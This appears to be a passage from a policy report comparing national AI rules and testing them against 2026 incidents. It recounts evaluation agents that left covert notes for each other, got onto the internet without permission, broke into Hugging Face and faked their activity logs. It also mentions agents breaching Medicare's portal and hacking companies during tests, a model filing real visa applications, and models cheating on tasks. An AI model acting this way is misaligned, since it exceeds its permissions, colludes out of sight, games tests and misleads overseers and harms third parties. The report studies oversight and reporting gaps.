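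The penalties are light, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000). Companies can be fined for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a representative, or disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. A company that neglects its safety duties would first receive an order, and could be fined only if it disobeyed. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, so it will impose no fines before January 2027. During the grace period, it plans to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious human rights violations.

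A large American developer would care far more about the order and the publicity than about $20,000. The Act gives the ministry a legal basis, which Britain's government lacks, for asking how a company assessed its largest models. But it does not generally require the ministry to approve those assessments before the models are released.

### Where South Korea fits in the Oxford scheme

South Korea is hard to classify as either a developer state or a deployer state. Naver, LG and other Korean companies train their own general-purpose models rather than only adapting foreign ones, but the country is not among the few that produce the strongest models. It also does not quite fit the grey zone that Hacker and colleagues describe, which covers intermediaries and companies that heavily modify other developers' work.

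The compute threshold makes the mismatch clearer. LG's EXAONE 4.0, released in July 2025, had a version with 32 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took:

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about a thirty-seventh of the threshold for the Act's safety duties. Newer Korean models may be closer to the threshold, but in 2025 the models near it came mainly from foreign companies. Most models large enough to be covered were in laboratories South Korea could not visit, and the models whose training it could most easily inspect were too small for the duties to apply.

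The distinction between developer and deployer states is more useful when applied to a particular model than to a whole country. South Korea is the developer state for EXAONE and a deployer state for GPT-6. If a Korean company trained a model above the threshold, the same law would let officials in Seoul supervise its development much more closely than they can supervise OpenAI's.

### Japan, India and Singapore: mostly guidance

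Japan's AI Promotion Act is binding but imposes few obligations on companies. Its principles cover AI from research to use, and Article 7 requires AI businesses to cooperate with government measures. The Act contains no fines, so a company that refused would mainly risk official criticism. The government's *AI Guidelines for Business* gives more practical advice, with separate voluntary recommendations for developers, providers and business users. Japan's privacy and copyright laws bind companies whether or not they use AI.

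Japan has the resources to train sizeable models. Its public supercomputer ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips and a stated peak of 6.22 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. At that speed, it would take 186 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. At a more realistic 40 per cent of the peak, it would take about 15 months, during which other researchers could not use the machine. A Japanese company could rent or build more computing power, but the public machine alone would not make Japan a place where frontier models are trained.

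India briefly tried to control releases. In March 2024 its technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. After objections from start-ups, the ministry replaced it two weeks later with a version that asked for warning labels instead. The non-binding *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 recommend relying on existing law for now.

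India has since tightened some of that existing law, and has required online platforms to label AI-generated media since February 2026. It also has a general data-protection statute, but under rules issued in November 2025, most of the statute's duties don't start until May 2027. The government's strongest power over foreign services, which predates these changes, is to order internet companies to block a service on grounds such as national security, as it did with TikTok in 2020. Blocking a service would not affect copies of open weights.

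Singapore's voluntary guidance includes a January 2026 framework for AI agents and the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), which covers data, testing, security and incident reporting. Companies must, however, comply with the Personal Data Protection Act, which allows fines of up to 10 per cent of local turnover for larger companies. A 2024 law also prohibits deepfakes of candidates during elections.

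### Comparing eight sets of rules on paper

Prabhakar and colleagues compare AI policies in all five countries, along with China, the United States and the EU. They began with thirteen jurisdictions and chose eight that differ in technical capacity and style of government. They say the sample is not representative, so it cannot show how common any approach is worldwide.

For each jurisdiction, an assessor scores the official documents against detailed criteria, using a scale that describes each level, and records the provision that supports each score. The criteria cover whether the documents address serious risks, apply to the whole life of an AI system, protect the people it affects and give institutions the means to carry out their promises. Public benefit and responsible innovation are assessed separately so that a generous research budget can't make up for weak protection.

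Prabhakar and colleagues also describe each country's computing power, economy and workforce, but these do not affect the scores. The differences in capacity are large. In 2024, private investment in AI was $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain. A country that promises independent testing can support it directly if it has its own computing resources, but may struggle to do so if it relies on foreign chips and cloud companies.

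According to one comparison, eight national approaches to regulating AI differ in legal force, institutional structure and the balance between promoting AI and protecting people, and countries do not fall neatly into two groups. Britain and South Korea are evidence for this, since both import most of their frontier models but have chosen quite different rules.

The scores measure what governments have written, and Prabhakar and colleagues make no claim about enforcement or results. The scores therefore leave out a good deal about importing countries. South Korea's written safety duties look strong, but because of the grace period, no company has yet been penalised for ignoring them. Britain's documents give AISI no right to demand access to a model, yet AISI staff have tested several before release.

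## Models used only inside the company: a test of each country's rules

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing inside the company left their test environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. Most of the rules described so far apply once a company launches a model, puts it on the market or supplies it to a customer, so this case is a good test of what they cover when a company does none of these things.

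### What happened in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the main model Internal Model 1 and says it is similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. The company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to find out how dangerous its models could be. It had left off many of the safeguards used in its public products because they would have hidden the models' full ability. The agents did not have permission to use the internet or, in most cases, to communicate with each other.

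The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks left notes for one another, got onto the internet and looked for the answers on other companies' systems. The unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those the agents discussed in their notes. About 1,200 agents found the notes and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The attack did not raise their scores, because they had misunderstood how OpenAI graded the test.

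| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over an internal OpenAI service |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an incident; its repairs happen to erase the notes, and testing resumes |
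| 10–13 July | Agents find exposed passwords and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counted more than 17,000 recorded events and reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign that anyone had altered the public models or datasets. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* says the agents could also have changed some of Hugging Face's private source code.

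OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but not that of the models in this evaluation. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

### What companies had to report, and to whom

The table runs the incident through each set of rules. For China, it supposes that a Chinese laboratory had done the same thing.

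| Rules | Was a report compulsory? | Who would receive it | What was left to goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed | The AI Office | An outside investigation, and sharing the lessons with other developers |
| California's SB 53 | No, according to state officials | The Office of Emergency Services | The whole account of the incident |
| New York's and Illinois's acts | No; neither applied until 2027, and both use California's definition | State authorities | The same as in California |
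| China's Interim Measures | No | Nobody | The same as in California |
| US federal framework | No | Nobody | The same as in California |

OpenAI published its first account within two days of the alert, faster than any of these laws would have required. It also told the EU's AI Office and allowed two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how the models had behaved. But OpenAI set the limits of that investigation. According to Mission Local, the researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards or its response had worked. As a result, nobody outside the company has reported on why the warning signs in May led to so little action.

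### European Union: the market and the meaning of "serious"

The AI Act's market trigger affects the two models differently. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, was probably on the EU market at the time of the break-in, because OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 to the public. However, the copies in the test had weaker safeguards than the ones on sale. Internal Model 1, which drove the attack, was never on any market. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model", and a week later added that it was a research prototype "never intended for public release". The second description makes it harder to apply a law that depends on a model being on the market.

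Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has set out the arguments for and against applying the Act to internal use. Article 2 supports applying it, because it covers companies that put an AI system "into service" in the EU, which the Act defines to include supplying a system for one's own use. Article 2 also covers organisations in the EU that use AI, and foreign systems whose output people use there. The arguments against are based on the exemptions for testing before launch and for systems and models built solely for scientific research.

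Recital 97 can support either side. It excuses a developer's own model from the duties on general-purpose models if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that some internal use counts. For example, a model that writes much of the code for a company's products might be essential to them. But a recital only helps to interpret the law. In addition, the phrase "into service" applies to AI systems, while the duty to report serious incidents with powerful models is in the rules on models.

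Apollo's arguments in favour are hard to apply to Internal Model 1. It was a research model in a test, apparently with no users in Europe, so both exemptions fit it fairly well. They would fit much less well if OpenAI's staff in Dublin used the same model every day.

Even if the Act covers a model, its developer must report only "serious" incidents. The definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025) includes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines. The stolen data and credentials might count as harm to property or a breach of privacy rights, but a company could reasonably dispute that.

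Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, say the definition arguably excludes the attack. They note that the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

Because OpenAI notified the AI Office, nobody had to settle the question. The Commission could not have punished a failure to report in July anyway, because its enforcement powers had not yet begun. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, so a company that is unsure whether it must report has little reason not to.

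### California: harm first, report afterwards

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four kinds require injury, death or catastrophic damage. Only the fourth, which covers deceptive models, can apply without such harm. The model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

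*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), by two lawyers at LawAI, checks these conditions against the facts known in July. They thought the condition about evaluations was arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment and not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, since nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The risk of catastrophe looked hardest to prove, because the attack caused little financial loss and no injuries.

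In August, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes it much easier to argue that the incident involved deception. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that current models could cause a real loss of control, which would make it harder for the company to maintain that the attack revealed no added risk. But the state had already answered by then. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. A spokesperson for the office told the site that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

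That is a fair description of what the legislature passed, but the rule is circular. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer, or how much risk the deception revealed, without the information a report would contain.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the attack. He may be right, since the bill's list of incidents included a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request. But it also required the incident to demonstrably increase the risk of mass harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection.

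SB 53 does impose one duty that applies to a model like Internal Model 1 before anyone is hurt. The company must submit confidential summaries of risks from internal use to the state's emergency office, Cal OES, which accepts them online alongside incident reports. But a summary can cover only what the company has assessed, and OpenAI's leaders did not understand what the agents were doing until late July. The state's attorney general has announced an investigation into the hack. If OpenAI broke a promise in its published safety framework, that would be a violation even if the incident was not reportable.

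### China and Washington: no release, no duty

If a laboratory in Hangzhou had run the same test, Article 2 of the Interim Measures would have exempted it, because the public in mainland China had no access to the model. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. But the reporting duty in the Measures covers illegal content and applies to providers of services offered to the public. China's cybersecurity laws would still apply to the break-in, and under rules in force since April 2026, an ethics committee would have had to review the research beforehand. The September 2026 framework warns of such incidents, but it is voluntary and does not require a laboratory to report one.

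The US federal framework is also tied to release. The 30 days of early government access end when outside partners first get a model. A model that will never go to outside partners has no such date, and its developer does not have to mention the model. On 26 June, the day of GPT-5.6's limited launch, agents gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's services. Federal officials were concentrating on the model about to be released, but another model, which was not due for release, posed the greater danger that summer.

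No federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, according to Fischer and Presta. The main American law on hacking is also hard to apply, because prosecutors must prove that someone intentionally entered a computer without permission. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

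In October the White House's new task force on AI said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way for them to do so (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents. Without a statute, the demand's force depends on what companies think the administration might do to them if they don't comply.

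Countries that import their models are in an even weaker position. South Korea's law does not cover a test in California that affects neither Korean users nor the Korean market. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists incident reporting and controls on internal deployment among the gaps in the country's rules.

### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

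*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a paper on American and EU rules, identified three problems in January 2026, six months before the attack. The scope of the rules is ambiguous, so they may not cover a model used only inside the company. Compliance checks happen at fixed points, but companies keep changing their internal models. Regulators also know much less than developers about those models and what they do.

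All three problems appear in the Hugging Face case. The dispute over whether the AI Act covers Internal Model 1 is about scope. Fixed checks might have missed the unauthorised communication between agents, which OpenAI found became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. An assessment at the start of that run might have found little, and a release report would never have been due. The gap in knowledge between the company and governments was widest from late May to July, when some of OpenAI's staff had seen the warning signs and no government had.

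Closing only one of these gaps would have limited value. Even if the EU declared that the Act covers internal models, the AI Office would still depend on developers to disclose that a particular model exists.

### Medicare and other incidents

OpenAI was much less open about another incident. In June, one of its agents breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. According to Fischer and Presta, the company waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister had called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

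The same company therefore took two days to voluntarily disclose one case and a month to disclose another in the same summer. One difference is that Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit. California's 15-day deadline would have required faster disclosure than in the Australian case, but only if the definition had covered the breach. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition used by the three states.

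Like OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have had such incidents. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. An Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website between May and August, as Hoefer recounts. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The applications did no damage, but they show that a test can affect the outside world without any hacking.

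### California's Executive Order N-9-26

Governor Newsom responded to the incidents on 18 September with State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It does not change what companies have to report, which would take a new law. It told a state agency to consult experts and recommend changes by 16 November, and listed four ideas to consider: 

- a wider definition of critical safety incidents that includes "a range of loss-of-control incidents"
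- independent checks of the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies file
- independent reviewers stationed inside the laboratories of large developers
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside tests of whether it works

Newsom's order revives parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The recommendations support wider incident reporting and would let the state order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

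The new definition would be the simplest change, and the order says it should cover the recently reported incidents. But a definition based on those incidents may not cover the next serious one. "Loss of control" is also hard to define. OpenAI eventually stopped its agents, so a company in its position might argue that it had never lost control and had only failed to notice what was happening.

Independent checks would make it harder for a company to file a flattering account of its precautions. In this case, they would have helped only if the reviewer had asked whether monitoring covered the evaluations, which a review of documents might easily miss.

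A reviewer working inside OpenAI might have recognised the importance of the notes in May. But reviewers who spend years in one company's offices may come to share its outlook, particularly if the company pays them. California also has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving such organisations, so it doesn't yet know how many would qualify.

The kill switch is the least relevant to what went wrong at OpenAI. The company began stopping the tests on the day of the alert, but by then the agents had been active for 11 days since testing resumed. A switch would have shortened the attack only if someone had known to use it. It would be more useful against a model that had copied itself to other computers, though a switch controlled by the developer might not work there.

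### LawAI's amendments

Arnold and Llerena would keep deception and loss of control as grounds for a report but would no longer require either one. Companies would also have to report events that were unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or exposed a security failure. An agency could refine this list, demand details and investigate. Current state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, from which officials would not have learned how secure the test environment was or how long the attack went unnoticed.

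One objection is that "unexpected" is even vaguer than "deceptive", so companies would have to guess what the agency wanted until it wrote detailed rules. A cautious company might report nearly everything. Writing reports also takes time from engineers who should be containing the attack. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a full report once the incident is over, with routine matters left to periodic reports.

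They also warn that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and no law says how thorough these must be, it can avoid reporting bad news by assessing less. They therefore propose minimum requirements for the assessments. This makes their proposal more demanding than a simple reporting rule, because the state would decide how laboratories study their own models.

Some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI models, even though the federal government is better placed to deal with a threat to national security. Sharing the reports more widely would make them more useful, but would also increase the chance that an attacker learns the details of an unrepaired flaw.

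### Near misses

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara's policy brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends that companies report near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious near misses and rules on which records developers must keep. One of its examples is an attempt by AI agents to insert malicious code into an open-source project. If such an attempt fails, it harms nobody, so a law that applies only after harm occurs will not cover it.

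The timeline at OpenAI is good evidence for this proposal. An agent first got onto the internet without permission on 26 May. With a 15-day deadline, a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Officials could at least have asked why testing continued.

That might not have happened, however, because the staff who saw the early signs did not make their importance clear to the leaders who handled the July outage, and the company could not have reported what its leaders did not understand. A legal duty would give managers a reason to build better internal channels, but doing so would take time.

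A reporting rule could also produce too many reports. METR found earlier in 2026 that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, so requiring a report of every attempt to break a test's rules could produce thousands a week. A narrower rule could apply only when a model reaches a network or computer that its developer had not authorised it to use. That would cover the events of late May and exclude most ordinary cheating, but it would miss a model that deceived its developer without leaving the test environment.

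### Protecting those who report

Companies may hesitate to report their own failures to a government that can fine them. GovAI proposes trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which give a company some protection from penalties if it reports early and candidly. A careless company could exploit such an arrangement to escape punishment just by reporting promptly. Limiting the protection to penalties for the reported event, and withdrawing it if the company doesn't fix the problem, would reduce that risk. Victims could still sue, since the protection would cover only penalties.

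SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. State officials later decided that even the full attack did not have to be reported, so an employee who told the state about the agents' notes when the team noticed them in May would have had difficulty showing that a few notes and some internet access were a catastrophic danger. Widening the definition of an incident would help such employees only if legislators changed the whistleblower rules to match.

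Companies can object that an employee who sees only part of an investigation may misread it, or may reveal a security flaw before it is fixed. These are good reasons to send reports to an official who can keep them confidential, but weaker reasons to leave the decision to the company, given how long the May warnings stayed inside OpenAI.

OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Its support should make a wider reporting duty easier to pass, but legislators will have to judge whether OpenAI's preferred version would have required the company to report what its staff saw in May.

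## Proposals to license, inspect or delay development

Under a licensing rule, officials decide beforehand whether a company may go ahead, rather than learning afterward what went wrong, as they do under a reporting rule. No government described so far requires companies to get its permission before training a general-purpose model. Since June 2026, however, several American proposals have moved toward such a requirement, and some come from people at the companies that would have to comply.

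### How licensed development would work

Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the law requires a licence. The company first registers the run, stating how much compute it will use, where the computers are and who will have access to the weights. Officials then know about the run before there is a model to test.

The company then submits a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. Britain has required these from operators of offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An AI company might argue that its model will be too weak to do serious harm, or that the test environment will contain the model and monitoring will catch any escape. The regulator looks for a weak step in the argument, such as OpenAI's monitoring in 2026, which did not cover the evaluations.

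Inspectors return during training because the company's forecast may be wrong. At agreed points, the company tests a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model. If the checkpoint is more capable than the company assumed in its safety case, the company pauses training and revises its precautions.

The next step is permission for internal use, which can be partial. A regulator might let a developer's staff use the model to fix bugs in products but not to design its successor. Release is a separate decision because it gives access to people who want to misuse the model, and releasing open weights needs the most caution.

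The power to stop the work has to apply throughout development. Pausing a training run is technically easy because companies already save checkpoints and can resume from one. It is harder to decide what evidence would justify stopping the work or granting a licence.

### Comparisons with drugs, aircraft, reactors and banks

Other industries have had decades to work out such standards. An American drug company needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test a drug on people and a separate approval to sell it, much like separate permissions to use a model internally and to release it. But the FDA approves a drug for stated illnesses, based on trials in people similar to the future patients. A general-purpose model has no stated use, and the people most likely to misuse it would not take part in a trial. An experimental drug also cannot leave the laboratory on its own, as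 an AI model might.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to airplanes, which must pass testing and auditing. Aviation regulators certify a design before airlines can use it, but test pilots fly prototypes first, so most of the danger during development falls on a small crew. Engineers also understand why wings break, and American rules generally require an airliner's structure to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Nobody can state a comparable margin for a model that might deceive its testers. Inspections can also lack independence. The American regulator relied heavily on Boeing's own employees to check the 737 MAX, and two crashes of that plane killed 346 people.

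Nuclear power is the closest parallel for licensing AI development, because an American company needs permission both to build a reactor and to run it, and government inspectors work permanently at each operating plant. But a reactor stays in one place and can't be copied quickly, as an AI model can. Regulators also know what a reactor is supposed to do, whereas an AI laboratory often trains a larger model partly to find out what it can do.

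Bank supervision deals better with a business that keeps changing, because examiners work inside large banks all year. But examiners may see a problem and not act. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

### Anthropic's framework and the employees' letter

In June 2026, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, written mainly for the US government. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would also publish a risk report at least every six months. An outside evaluator would see the unredacted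 report, examine the most capable models and publish its own assessment.

A government agency could then fine a company, bar it from deploying further models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic lists four grounds for action: missing documents, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator who had too little time or access, and a finding by the company or evaluator that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. One optional safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, so officials could not use this law to address a danger that the company and its evaluator had both missed. The framework gives the agency no power to halt training.

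On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* includes the full text and reports 1,224 signatures. In early figures given there, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

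The signatories want government involvement because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma. In September, the legislators who led work on the three state laws on frontier models called on laboratories to pace development together, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). But rivals who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, as an OpenAI signatory of the employees' letter pointed out. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, criticized the employees' letter for playing down the danger.

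### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a bill by three Republicans and three Democrats. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), it went to committee on 23 July. Its sponsors will have to introduce the bill again if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Like the state laws, the bill applies once a company starts training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives this figure more clearly than the bill, whose text is garbled. "Large" developers, those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to register each year, follow a published safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. They could not develop a frontier model without registering, but the registration form, much like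 New York's, has no questions about a planned training run. Unlike the states, the federal government would set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks.

"Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate, including those for internal use, and report at least every six months. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could be allowed to carry a good deal of risk.

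In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, internal use or deployment of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on fresh findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

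Under these rules, the government would have had to state its reasons for the June 2026 directive against Anthropic and the conditions for lifting it, and show the company its evidence at a hearing if the company asked for one. Anthropic might still have been unable to challenge the directive in court, because the bill generally bars judicial review of provisional orders and the June suspension lasted only 18 days. The bill also makes emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, although an administration could give a different reason, such as keeping technology from China.

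Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours, since "loss of control" counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt. An emergency order to stop the tests would have been harder to justify, because it requires a catastrophic risk, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as the state laws.

### Amodei's November plan

In an essay published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further than Anthropic's June framework. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposes five elements for a law, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Companies would assess risks whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use. The government or licensed testers would examine models, with power to block both releases and internal training. Evaluators with access like an employee's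 would work inside laboratories, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Finally, they could not train or deploy models past certain levels of capability without matching progress in safety and security.

This is how the three proposals cover the steps of a licensed training run:

| Step | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Amodei's plan, November |
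|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Yearly, for the company and not each run | No separate registration |
| Safety case | Risk reports every six months | Safety framework that meets federal minimums | Risk assessment when training or internal use starts |
| Inspection | Outside evaluator reviews reports and models | Licensed verifier for very large developers | Evaluators inside the laboratory |
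| Permission for internal use | Not required | Not required | Wait before building a successor; testers can block internal training |
| Permission for release | Not required, but an agency can block later releases | Not required | Testers can block release |
| Power to stop training | None | In an emergency | Yes |

Amodei's plan comes closest to a licence, but it is an outline and leaves open many questions that the FRONTIER Act settles, such as how a company appeals. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. Amodei instead wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

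Another bill in Congress, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit models to the Energy Department for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A Senate draft from September 2026 would override state laws, create a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level AI department (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

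### Defining self-improvement and counting the days

A law against self-improving AI has to define what it forbids. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. No laboratory has such a system, so a ban using that definition would not affect any current work, including the use of AI that already helps Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

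Amodei accepts that self-improvement is a spectrum, from writing code that filters data to building a successor without human involvement. The proposed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait.

This avoids defining full self-improvement, but lawmakers would still have to define "significantly greater" and "improve". A company might train a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. Anthropic's voluntary version of the wait exempts safety and security work, but software that stops training runs from crashing could count as both security and capability research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes that AI should not improve AI without human approval, but nobody has settled what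 makes approval meaningful. Access logs may be a more practical test, because an evaluator inside the company can check which models were connected to the research computers even when people disagree about what the work was for.

The wait might also be too short to matter. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of models would put AI beyond human control, in which case the company's wait would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days per generation would delay it by 360 to 540 days.

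The proposed 60-day wait would take away only a company's newest model, so researchers would keep working with the previous one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If so, 60 days without any AI help would set the company back about 30 days, and the proposed wait would set it back less. The wait is more valuable as time to test a model before it starts to influence its successors than as a way to slow progress.

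### Who benefits from the rules

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Dario Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some people who favour regulation are also suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slower one.

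Supporters usually reply that these rules cover very few companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the act applies to "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone. The waiting period would also constrain whichever company had just trained the strongest model, and at present that might well be Anthropic. A company that wanted light regulation would also be unlikely to ask Congress to let states go further.

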